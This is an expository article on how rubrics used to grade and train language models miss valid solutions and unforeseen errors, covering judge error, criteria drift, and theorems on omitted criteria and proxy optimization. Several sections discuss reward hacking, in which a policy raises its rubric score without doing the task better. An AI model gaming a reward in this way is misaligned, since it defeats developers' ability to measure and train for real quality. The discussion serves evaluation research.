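# Incomplete rubrics: valid solutions and errors that rubric authors did not foresee

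## Rubric grading and the objection that authors cannot foresee everything

A rubric is a finite list of written criteria, each with a weight, that a grader uses to score an answer to a task. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, adopted rubrics because much of what these systems now produce has no answer key. A program can check the answer to a sum against the right number, but it can't check a legal memo or a company valuation this way, because a good answer has to get many things right at once and two good answers may look quite different.

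The rubric author, a person or a model, writes the criteria. The evaluated model answers the task. The judge, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. In most systems the author finishes the rubric before the evaluated model starts, so a common objection to rubric grading is that authors can list only what they thought of. A model that is better at the task than the author may find good solutions, or make mistakes, that the author did not imagine.

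### From criteria to a score

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,100 professional tasks written by 182 specialists in finance and law, who also wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for each task. Each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of an answer, and it has a whole-number weight between −10 and 10. Criteria with positive weights describe what a good answer contains, while those with negative weights describe faults, such as discussing an irrelevant tax provision.

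Experts are expensive, so many developers have a model write the criteria instead. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a large set of questions in medicine and science, each with a reference solution (a known good answer), and had it write 7 to 20 criteria per question. A rubric made this way starts from one answer, and its quality depends on the quality of that answer.

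The judge then returns 1 for each criterion that holds and 0 for each that does not. The usual way to combine the verdicts is a normalized weighted sum, the rule that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) takes as standard. In simplified notation:

$$\text{score}=\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{w_1 v_1+w_2 v_2+\dots+w_m v_m}{W}\right)\right)$$

$m$ is the number of criteria, $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is the verdict on it. $W$ is the sum of the positive weights, the most an answer could earn. The minimum and maximum keep the score between 0 and 1, so an answer whose penalties exceed its credits scores 0.

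Suppose a tenant asks how to contest an eviction notice, and the rubric has four criteria: the answer states the deadline for replying (weight 9), names the form to file (5), advises keeping copies of all letters (2), and tells the tenant to stop paying rent (−6). The maximum score is 9 + 5 + 2 = 16. One answer states the deadline and advises keeping copies, but also tells the tenant to stop paying rent. It scores (9 + 2 − 6)/16, or about 0.31. Another answer names the form and advises keeping copies, but leaves out the deadline. It scores 7/16, or about 0.44, although a tenant who relies on it may lose the case by replying too late. When weights are summed, credit on easy criteria makes up for failure on a critical one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this property compensation.

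Other scoring rules change how much damage a bad criterion does. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks for AI agents, a task passes only if every criterion passes. One badly written criterion can therefore fail the whole answer, whereas a weighted sum would deduct only that criterion's share. The judge in *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on training models to write research reports, can give half credit. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the entire list of criteria and asking for one overall rating, which leaves the weighing to the judge.

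Both the weighted sum and the all-or-nothing rule calculate the score from the verdicts alone, so two answers with the same verdicts get the same score, however else they differ. An omitted criterion is a quality that matters for the task but that no line of the rubric checks, and neither formula has a term for it.

### Where rubrics are in use

Many benchmarks for open-ended work now use rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists more than two dozen. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians. PaperBench divides the reproduction of machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately scored items, and according to the survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all adopted it into their safety frameworks. Even a single task can have a long rubric. *Verifying Agents in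 Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses investment-banking assignments that take a banker five hours on average, and the expert rubrics for its 24 tasks have 67 to 128 criteria each.

The same scores are also used for training. In reinforcement learning, each answer a model produces receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the reward is the rubric score, and the model being trained is called the policy.

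Gunjal and colleagues treated rubric rewards as an extension of a method that already worked in mathematics and programming, where the reward comes from matching a known answer or passing a test. That method is equivalent to using a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. With a full rubric, they could train on medical and scientific questions that have no single checkable answer. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a judge scored them against the rubric, and training favored the higher-scoring ones. On HealthBench, their best variant beat a policy trained on a judge's direct 1-to-10 ratings by up to 31% in relative terms. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (late 2026) describes rubric rewards as increasingly common in training for long research and planning tasks.

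An omitted criterion does more harm in training than in a benchmark, where it makes a published score less accurate. Training changes the policy in whatever way raises its score, and a quality that the rubric leaves out can decline without lowering the reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward without doing the intended task any better.

### The Total column

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing rubrics against attempted solutions, uses an invented example to show how a reasonable rubric can miss something. A user supplies a sales workbook and asks for a Total column on the third-quarter sheet, with the other sheets left alone. The rubric has three criteria: the sheet gains a column labelled Total, each total equals the sum of that row's monthly values, and no other sheet changes.

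Three attempts come in. One puts a live formula, such as =SUM(B2:D2), in every row. Another computes the same numbers and pastes them in as constants. The last uses live formulas but also restyles a header on a different sheet. With a weight of 1 on each criterion, the verdicts and scores are these:

| | Live formulas | Pasted constants | Live formulas, header restyled elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
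| Column labelled Total | yes | yes | yes |
| Totals equal the row sums | yes | yes | yes |
| No other sheet changed | yes | yes | depends on the judge |
| Score | 1 | 1 | 1 or 0.67 |

The workbook with live formulas and the one with pasted constants both get full marks, but the one with formulas is better. Suppose the sales in one row are 100, 120 and 130, so both workbooks show a total of 350. If the user corrects the 120 to 150 the following week, the workbook with formulas shows 380, while the other still shows 350 with no warning that the total is out of date. Both workbooks met the criterion about row sums when they were graded, and the rubric has no criterion for what happens when the sales figures change later.

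Only another criterion can break this tie. Changing the weights would not help, because both attempts meet every criterion, and a more careful judge would still answer yes to all three for each attempt. Adding "each total is a live formula", also with weight 1, gives the attempt with formulas 4/4 and the attempt with constants 3/4.

That addition can be worded too narrowly, though. If the author has one solution in mind and writes "each total uses the SUM function", an attempt that uses =B2+C2+D2 loses the point, and under the all-or-nothing rule fails outright, even though it does everything the user wanted.

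The restyled header is a problem of vagueness. The rubric doesn't specify whether a change of style counts as a change to the sheet, so two judges may disagree without either being clearly wrong. Hasanbeig and colleagues class such a criterion as non-checkable, and they class the missing criterion about live formulas separately, as incompleteness.

### The objection in three claims

People often object that a rubric cannot keep up with a very capable model. This objection is easier to test as three separate claims.

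1. Rubrics mark down valid work that their authors did not imagine. Such an answer is a false fail. The =B2+C2+D2 column is one.
2. Rubrics pass errors that their authors did not imagine. A defective answer with a good score is a false pass. The pasted constants are one, if the user expects to edit the figures later.
3. Both failures get worse as the capability gap widens, that is, as the evaluated model pulls further ahead of the rubric author at the task in question.

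False fails lower a score and false passes raise it, so they can cancel out in an average. If 60 of 100 answers are valid, and the rubric fails 10 of the valid answers and passes 10 of the defective ones, the reported pass rate is the correct 60%, but 20 answers have the wrong grade. A benchmark that publishes only the average hides these errors, but they still affect a policy in training because each answer is rewarded separately.

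Counting either failure requires a standard of validity from outside the rubric, such as an expert's opinion of the whole answer, a stricter test, or a reference solution. That standard can also be wrong. Hasanbeig and colleagues used a benchmark's reference workbooks as the standard in their experiments and found that some of the workbooks contained errors.

The claim about the capability gap does not follow from the other two. The Total column example involves no such gap, because any regular spreadsheet user knows why live formulas are better, and a rubric author who saw the two attempts side by side would immediately add the missing line. Ordinary oversight is enough to produce a false pass. The gap might add a harder case, in which authors see the answer and still do not recognize what is good or bad about it.

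A stronger model might also lead to fewer grading errors, because it makes fewer mistakes and may be better at guessing what the rubric's author had in mind. Whether false passes then "get worse" depends on how one measures them. Suppose a weaker model gives 40 defective answers in 100 and the rubric catches 30, leaving 10 false passes. A stronger model gives 8 defective answers in 100 and the rubric catches 2, leaving 6. There are fewer false passes, but the share of defective answers that the rubric misses has risen from a quarter to three quarters. Someone choosing a model for everyday use would care more about the number of false passes, while someone relying on the rubric to find the remaining errors would care more about the share it misses.

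All three claims conflict with a standard that rubric authors set for themselves. Under PRBench's instructions, the criteria together should "cover all aspects of a perfect response", and Gunjal and colleagues also list comprehensive coverage as a feature of a good rubric. To check PRBench, an independent expert marked each criterion as agree or disagree, and Akyürek and colleagues report 93.9% agreement. This is good evidence that the listed criteria belong in the rubrics, but it is little evidence of coverage, because voting on listed criteria cannot reveal missing ones.

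### Judge error is a separate problem

A bad answer can also get a good score because the judge misapplied a sound criterion. Suppose the tenant's rubric requires the answer to state the deadline and the day it runs from. An answer gives only the deadline, and the judge credits it anyway. The rubric's author foresaw this omission and wrote a criterion that covers it, so the judge needs fixing.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that this mistake is common. They compared the judges that supply rewards during training with a panel of three stronger models, all applying the same rubrics to the same answers, so any disagreement comes from the judging. On medical questions, a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria, and a better one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1%. Across their training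 runs, they collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that the whole panel refused. In about a third of these cases, the criterion had several required parts and the answer supplied only some of them.

Much of the research on rubric grading measures only this kind of error. Dücker and colleagues had two practicing bankers decide independently whether each of 2,464 criteria was met, with a senior reviewer settling disagreements, and then scored automated judges on how well they matched those decisions. The work is careful, but it takes the rubrics as given. A judge could match the bankers on every criterion and still pass a financial model with a flaw that none of its hundred or so criteria mentions.

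Finding what a rubric leaves out requires comparing it with something else. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, uses experts' criticisms for this and reports two figures. The first, rubric coverage, is the share of those criticisms that the rubric addresses at all, so low coverage means the rubric is incomplete. The second is the share of covered criticisms on which the automated verdict agrees with the expert's. If that share is low, it suggests a bad judge or a badly worded criterion.

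Mahmoud and colleagues compare judges who have the rubric with equally strong judges who rate whole answers without one (rubric-free judging). If the two disagree about which answer is better, the cause is less likely to be sloppy reading of the criteria and more likely to be the criteria themselves. The researchers found such disagreement even after training with the better judge. However, their main policy was a 7-billion-parameter model, far weaker than the models on the panel. The result shows that incomplete rubrics can mislead even when the policy is no more capable than the judges, but it does not test the claim about a widening gap.

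## Why a finite list of criteria leaves things out

A rubric author may forget to ask for live formulas in the Total column because they were in a hurry, and more time would fix that. But people often learn what they want from an answer only by reading answers, and more time helps less with the gaps this causes.

### Graders find criteria while grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a study in which nine software practitioners wrote checks for a language model's outputs using EvalGen. This tool drafts yes/no checks and keeps the versions that best match the user's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. In the default task, which was easy, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick up to three well-known entities out of each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks they liked.

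Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't anticipated. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants started with a rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require this only of most entities. Another participant noticed that some outputs copied a hashtag such as #Nike while others listed Nike without the symbol, and had to work out what the rule against hashtags was for. This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

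The researchers use the term "criteria drift" for this change of criteria during grading. They describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria.

Writing criteria in advance was still useful, because the list covered most of what these users cared about. GPT-4 suggested criteria from the prompt alone, and eight of the nine participants were pleased that the suggestions matched what they wanted. They typically deleted some and added one or two that GPT-4 had missed.

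The study was small and its participants volunteered through a Twitter post, so the proportions mean little. Participants' criteria drifted even though there was no capability gap, since a careful person could do the tweet task at least as well as GPT-3.5-Turbo. Adding a criterion for a newly noticed fault fills a gap in the list. Relaxing "all" to "most" may correct a rule that was too strict, or it may lower the standard to what the model can do, and the study had no outside standard for telling which had happened. The researchers doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs in front of them. They also expect that switching to a new model can cause more drift.

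In the 1980s, the education researcher D. Royce Sadler distinguished manifest criteria, which an assessor consciously applies, from latent criteria, which stay in the background until something in a piece of work brings them to mind. A teacher may not think of tone as a criterion until a student hands in a flippant essay on a famine. Someone writing a rubric in advance can record the manifest criteria but has no reliable way to recall the latent ones, because the work itself triggers them.

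In a 2009 article on preset criteria in university grading, Sadler described how an essay can strike a teacher as excellent overall yet earn only fair marks on the listed criteria, or the reverse. Sometimes the teacher can name the quality that explains the difference and sees that it isn't on the list. Sadler concluded that preset criteria do not capture the full complexity of expert judgment. However, overall impressions are unreliable too, which is one reason schools adopted rubrics, so when the impression and the rubric score disagree, the impression may be wrong.

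Samuel Messick, a psychologist who worked on educational testing, supplied the standard terms for two ways a test can go wrong. A construct is the ability or quality that a tester wants to measure. Construct underrepresentation means the test is too narrow and leaves out part of the construct, as a driving test without parking would. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores also depend on something else, as they would if the examiner gave directions in a language some drivers barely spoke. In the Total column example, the missing line about live formulas causes construct underrepresentation, and a line requiring the SUM function adds construct-irrelevant variance.

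In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) apply Messick's idea to rubrics for creative writing. They argue that no rubric with a finite number of dimensions can represent the whole construct, because writing can be good in a way that nobody anticipated. They add that literary qualities depend on each other, so scoring each one separately and adding up the scores misses how well they fit together. For example, a character's psychology shapes the logic of the plot, which limits the tone.

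The point about fit is a stronger objection to adding up separate qualities than to written criteria, since an author can write a criterion about fit, such as "the tone suits what the narrator knows". Every finite list of criteria for a novel is probably incomplete, but the omissions could matter a lot or a little. For a task like adding a column to a workbook, two or three more criteria may cover nearly everything the user cares about.

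### Defects that reviewers find in real rubrics

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, used Messick's distinction to sort the faults of rubrics for language models. They collected 85 rubrics from five sources, two with rubrics written by people and three with criteria written by models, and 255 expert annotations. In the first round, experts criticized the rubrics freely. GPT-5.2 grouped their complaints into proposed categories, and the experts revised these over three more rounds, until they found no new kinds of failure in new rubrics. The final list, called RIFT, has nine failure modes, two of which correspond closely to the omissions and wrongful criteria discussed here.

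A rubric has missing criteria when the prompt implies a checkable requirement that no criterion lets a grader evaluate. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone, grammar and spelling. A criterion is rigid when it is stricter or narrower than the prompt, such as when a task asks for Python code to parse a file and the rubric requires a particular library. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, defines missing criteria in nearly the same way, but groups rigid criteria with misaligned ones, which grade the wrong objective or rest on a false assumption.

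"Missing criteria" in this sense is narrower than "omitted criterion" in the objection to rubrics. A reviewer needs only the prompt and the rubric to look for requirements that the prompt implies. Such a review would not reveal an error that neither the author nor the reviewer can imagine.

Both faults recur in the 255 annotations. The instructions for revising the list allowed a new category only if several critiques raised the same issue. The annotations do not show how common these faults are in rubrics generally, because Aich and colleagues gathered the complaints to build categories and did not draw a representative sample.

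Their experiments show how hard it is to spot an omission. They deleted half the criteria, about seven on average, from each of 60 rubrics written by human experts. Half of the rubrics came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Five simulated experts, played by GPT-5.5, then rated whether each remaining criterion was essential to the task. The average rating did not change significantly, because the remaining criteria were as good as before. A measure of how well the rubric covers the task's objectives fell, but only modestly. The simulated experts had drawn up those objectives from the task instruction, so this measure compares the rubric with another list written in advance.

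A simple statistical classifier was 75.0% accurate at identifying which of eight kinds of damage researchers had done to a rubric. But it compared each damaged rubric with the undamaged original, which makes a drop in the number of criteria easy to detect. An author whose rubric has a real gap has no complete version to compare it with. When Claude Opus 4.8 had only the instruction and the rubric, it answered correctly 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Some of the undamaged rubrics it flagged may have had real gaps, since nobody had established that the originals were complete.

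Aich and colleagues also counted a related fault in the original rubrics. In 10 of the 48 they could score, criteria that the simulated experts considered less essential tended to carry more weight. Here the human authors and a language model disagree, and either could be right. On average, an answer that failed only the lightest of a rubric's essential criteria would also keep 95% of the score, so listing a requirement has little effect if it carries almost no weight.

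### How much an omission can distort training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of an incomplete rubric. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Another adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Both get full marks. The claim about specificity is false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, but the paper presents it as a merit that the rubric overlooks. Someone who revised the rubric after reading these two answers could easily add a criterion that rewards an error.

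Rezaei and colleagues propose adding criteria during training, and they motivate this with a proposition about how far an incomplete rubric can mislead the training algorithm. Suppose that a complete set of true criteria exists, and that the rubric contains some of them, the set $E$, and omits the rest, the set $I$. With $w$ for weights and $v$ for verdicts of 0 or 1, the true reward $U$ and the rubric's reward $R$ are

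$$U=\sum_{i\in E} w_i v_i+\sum_{k\in I} w_k v_k,\qquad R=\sum_{i\in E} w_i v_i .$$

At each step, training moves the policy's parameters in a direction called the gradient. For each answer, let $s$ be the change in parameters that would most quickly make that answer more likely (formally, the derivative of the log of its probability). The gradient is the average of $s$ times the reward, so answers with high rewards pull harder. Write $g_U$ for the gradient under the true reward and $g_R$ for the gradient under the rubric. The proposition is that

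$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2}\ \sum_{k\in I}|w_k| .$$

The error in the gradient is at most the total omitted weight, ignoring signs, times a factor that depends on the policy.

The proof is short. Let $Y=U-R$, which is what the omitted criteria would have added to the reward. Subtracting the two gradients gives $g_U-g_R=\mathbb{E}[sY]$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, gives

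$$\lVert\mathbb{E}[sY]\rVert\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Y^2]} .$$

Each verdict is 0 or 1, so the size of $Y$ can never exceed the sum of the omitted weights without their signs. Putting that sum in place of $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Y^2]}$ gives the result. (The published proof writes its last steps as equalities, where only "at most" holds in general.)

A policy with a single adjustable parameter might produce live formulas half the time and pasted constants half the time. In the usual setup, $s$ is then 0.5 for live formulas and −0.5 for constants. The original rubric gives each attempt 3 points in the Total column, so the two terms cancel and the gradient is 0. Adding a criterion of weight 1 for live formulas would make the totals 4 and 3, and the gradient would be (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3)/2 = 0.25 in favor of live formulas. The error is therefore 0.25, within the proposition's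 limit of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the missing criterion deserved a weight of 6, the error would be 1.5 and the limit 3.

The actual error can be far below the limit, even when the omitted weight is large. If the policy already used live formulas 99% of the time, the same omission with weight 1 would cause an error of about 0.01, against a limit of about 0.10. If the policy always used them, the error would be zero, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the gradient unchanged. An omitted criterion therefore causes an error only when some answers to a prompt meet it and others don't.

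The proposition also covers only omissions. It assumes that every listed criterion belongs in the true set, with the right weight and a correct verdict. A criterion that demands the SUM function breaks this assumption. If half of a policy's attempts used SUM and half used =B2+C2+D2, the true reward would be the same for both, but the rubric would push the policy toward SUM with a gradient of 0.25. The proof would also work for this case if Rezaei and colleagues added the weights of wrongful criteria to the total, but they do not. The proof also leaves out the step in their training method that rescales each prompt's rewards by their average and spread, so the omitted weight is only a rough guide to the damage in practice.

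### A reward that the rubric cannot track

Rezaei and colleagues assume that the rubric captures part of the truth, while Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, consider a rubric that may capture none of it. Their method, also called CARMO, has a language model write new criteria for each query before scoring. The paper includes a theorem to explain why a fixed list might not be enough.

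Treat each criterion as a rule that assigns a number to every pair of query and answer, and treat the true reward in the same way. A score is a weighted sum of the criteria plus a constant. The theorem is that for any finite set of criteria $c_1,\dots,c_n$ there is a true reward $R$, which varies from answer to answer, that has zero correlation with every such score. The best available prediction is then just the average of $R$, and the error is as large as if there were no rubric:

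$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i c_i-\beta\Big)^2\Big]=\mathrm{Var}(R).$$

The proof treats each criterion, minus its average, as an arrow in a space where arrows at right angles have zero correlation. Weighted sums of $n$ arrows fill at most $n$ dimensions. If there are enough different answers, the space of all possible rewards has more than $n$ dimensions, so it contains a reward at right angles to every weighted sum of the criteria. The rubric misses this reward because it is uncorrelated with any score the rubric can produce.

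Such a reward need not be strange. Suppose a user asks for a sales table in either dollars or euros, as long as the header names the right currency. A rubric author who has euros in mind writes two criteria, and four kinds of workbook come in equally often:

| Workbook | Figures in euros | Header says euros | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted and relabelled | yes | yes | yes |
| Converted only | yes | no | no |
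| Relabelled only | no | yes | no |
| Left in dollars | no | no | yes |

Half of the workbooks with figures in euros are acceptable, and so are half of those with figures in dollars. The proportions are the same for headers that name euros and headers that name dollars. Neither criterion is correlated with acceptability, so no choice of weights will help. This is the kind of dependence between qualities that Zou and Xu meant. But a single criterion, "the header names the currency of the figures", solves the problem, and so would a rule that gave credit when the two original verdicts agreed. The theorem applies only to weighted sums of the criteria already on the list.

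Gupta and colleagues fix the rubric first and then find a reward that it misses, whereas rubric authors start with something they care about and look for criteria that track it. The theorem does not rule out success at the second task. The missed reward may also be one that nobody wants, such as a preference for some odd pattern in an answer's punctuation. Because CARMO's own lists are finite, each of them misses some reward as well. Writing fresh criteria for every query helps only if they are better suited to what the user wants, which has to be tested experimentally.

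Gupta and colleagues write that they do not intend their theorems to refute fixed rubrics in complex real settings. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues summarize the work as showing that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex reward functions, which is a different claim. The theorem contains no measure of complexity, and the reward in the currency example is very simple.

### When optimizing an incomplete list lowers true value

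A reward that ignores something valuable may still do good if the qualities it measures improve. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when such a reward does harm overall. In their model, a person's utility, or true value, rises with each of $L$ attributes of the world. An agent maximizes a proxy for this utility that depends on only some of the attributes. A constraint limits the possible combinations, so an agent at the limit can raise one attribute only by lowering another. For a rubric, the attributes would be qualities of an answer, the proxy would be the rubric score, and the constraint might be a word limit.

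Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being. The figures could then run as follows:

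| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As the proxy keeps rising, true value rises at first, then falls below where it started. This happened in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulations for every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy.

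They prove that if the process converges, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could get a higher proxy score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a listed attribute.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which true value falls below any chosen level $u$. Some state has the highest proxy score among all those with true value of at least $u$. From that state, the agent can again lower an unlisted attribute and raise a listed one, which gives a higher proxy score than any state worth at least $u$ can have. An agent that keeps pushing toward the maximum proxy score must therefore reach states worth less than $u$.

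This argument needs several assumptions, and some of them fit rubrics poorly:

- The attributes compete for a limited resource. This is plausible for a report with a strict word limit, but less so when one correction makes an answer both clearer and more accurate.
- The proxy always rewards more of a listed attribute. A rubric of yes/no criteria stops doing so once an answer meets them all, and the policy then gains nothing by sacrificing other qualities.
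- The agent pushes the proxy toward its maximum, and nobody changes the proxy along the way.
- At least one unlisted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains on the others. In the table, the floor of zero stops true value from falling below 14.1.
- The states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ form what mathematicians call a compact set, whatever the level $u$. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute, with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure this.

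The last condition is both necessary and sufficient for the guarantee. When it fails, an agent can pursue at least one incomplete proxy indefinitely while true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small increases in the proxy increase true value if the proxy lists the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of the limited resource and the agent wastes nothing. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement are scarce, and improving them adds seven times as much value per unit of resource as improving diversity or well-being. By the midpoint, improving any of the four adds the same value per unit, and increasing the same proxy further does harm. An incomplete rubric can therefore be useful for a small amount of training but harmful if training continues too long.

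However, a long training run is not the same as a more capable model, and none of these results describes how omissions change as the evaluated model becomes more capable than the rubric author. Rezaei and colleagues take the omitted weight as given, the theorem from *CARMO* includes no evaluated model, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell hold the limit on possible states fixed. One crude way to represent a more capable system is to raise that limit in the example from 100 to 400. Fully optimizing the same proxy then gives a true value of 28.3, above the starting value of 16, even though diversity and well-being are still at zero. The best possible value rises to 40, so the shortfall doubles from 5.9 to 11.7. In this example, the more capable system is more useful to the designer but also falls further short of what it could have achieved.

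## Valid solutions that a rubric marks down

An author who requires the SUM function mistakes a detail of one solution for part of the task. Authors who work from a reference solution can make this mistake several times in one rubric, because the quickest way to write criteria is to break the reference into steps and award points for each. The rubric then requires every solution to follow those steps.

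### From a reference solution to a list of steps

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) wrote rubrics this way for 145 math competition problems. They gave Gemini-2.5-Pro each problem with one or more human solutions and had it write a 7-point rubric. They instructed the model to treat the official solution as authoritative and break it into checkpoints. If a problem had more than one legitimate approach, the model could write a separate chain of checkpoints for each.

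Two experts reviewed early model-generated marking schemes and rated most of them highly, but noticed that partial credit usually followed the steps of the official solution. For one olympiad problem, the contest's own scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the student had proved, by any argument, while the generated scheme gave it for successive steps of the official proof. The experts said this happened because a model can't anticipate other strategies unless it is shown examples.

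Whether a new approach breaks a criterion depends on what the criterion is about:

- **Result.** "Each total equals the sum of that row's values" holds for any correct method. A new approach breaks such a criterion only if the task has several acceptable results and the author listed one, or if the criterion rejects an equivalent way of writing the result.
- **Method.** "Applies induction" fails every solution that takes another route, however good it is.
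- **Form.** "The column is labelled Total" has little to do with how the solver found the totals, so a new approach usually meets it. The exception is a form that only one method produces, such as a typed number where another method would leave a formula.

A criterion that appears to check a result can in fact require a particular method. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) prints a generated marking scheme for a counting problem. Two paths cross a grid, moving one unit up or right at a time, one from (0,0) to (4,4) and the other from (2,0) to (6,4), and the solver must find how many pairs of paths never meet. The scheme follows a standard solution, which subtracts the 3,150 pairs that meet from the total of 4,900. It gives 1 point for the final answer, 1,750, and 6 points for the steps of the subtraction. A solver could instead follow both paths diagonal by diagonal and add up the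 pairs that have stayed apart. This method is slower but valid, and it never produces the numbers 4,900 and 3,150, so the scheme, read literally, gives it 1 point out of 7.

Some generated schemes allow for more than one approach. For a geometry problem, Gemini 3 Pro wrote one chain of checkpoints for the main approach and another for a direct argument from angles. This helps with the alternatives an author can think of.

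### An induction scheme and a pairing proof

Suppose the task is to prove that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every positive integer n, and the reference solution uses induction. It checks the formula for n = 1, assumes it for some number k, and adds k + 1 to both sides to get the formula for k + 1. The rubric author assigns 7 points: 1 for the base case, 1 for stating the inductive hypothesis, 4 for the inductive step, and 1 for concluding that the formula holds for every n.

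A student writes the sum S forwards and, underneath, backwards:

$$\begin{aligned} S &= 1 + 2 + \dots + n\\ S &= n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 \end{aligned}$$

Each column adds up to n + 1, and there are n columns, so 2S = n(n + 1) and S = n(n + 1)/2. This is a complete proof.

| Criterion | Points | Read literally | Matched by logical role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the case n = 1 | 1 | 0 | no counterpart |
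| States the hypothesis for k | 1 | 0 | no counterpart |
| Derives the formula for k + 1 | 4 | 0 | 4, for the argument about columns |
| Concludes for every n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 1 | 5 |

If the judge matches steps by their logical role, the pairing proof recovers most of the points. The argument about columns is the main part of the proof, as the inductive step is in the reference. But the pairing proof assumes nothing about smaller cases, so it has no induction hypothesis and needs no base case. A lenient judge could count the argument as covering the base case, n = 1, where a single column adds up to 2, but nothing in the proof corresponds to the hypothesis.

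To award 7, the judge has to decide that the proof is complete without the missing steps. The judge can do this only by checking the proof itself, without help from the scheme.

Incomplete work is harder to grade. Suppose another student pairs 1 with n, 2 with n − 1 and so on, and multiplies n/2 pairs by n + 1. When n is odd, the middle number has no partner, so the argument works only for even n. The gap is easy to repair, but the scheme has no line for it because its author never considered this method. The judge has to estimate how much of the proof is missing, and could defend a score of 3, 5 or 6 points.

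### Olympiad proofs with and without a marking scheme

Ma and colleagues collected 435 proofs of their 145 problems, one per problem from each of o3, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Experts with a background in mathematics competitions scored the proofs from 0 to 7. They were told to use the marking schemes as a detailed guide and to credit valid alternatives. At least two experts graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

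The evaluated models were no stronger than the people who wrote the reference solutions. Even the best model scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems.

The researchers then compared automated judges with the experts, varying what each judge received besides the problem and the proof. The results for o3, the most accurate judge overall, were:

| Extra material for the judge | Average error, in points | Within one point of the experts | Average over-scoring |
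|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |

Marking schemes made grading much more accurate, even though a model had derived them from particular solutions. Without them, this judge would have lost far more accuracy than it could plausibly have gained by no longer failing the occasional valid solution.

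When the judge had both documents, its prompt also included a rule for alternative approaches. Mathematical validity took priority over the marking scheme, which was advisory. If a proof used a different but valid method, the judge had to match the proof's steps to checkpoints with the same logical role and award those points. The judge could not deduct points for a missing step that the proof's method didn't need. Under this rule, the pairing proof gets 7.

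Ma and colleagues also tried a strict prompt, which required the judge to follow the scheme, with the same documents:

| Judge | Error, flexible prompt | Error, strict prompt | Over-scoring, flexible | Over-scoring, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
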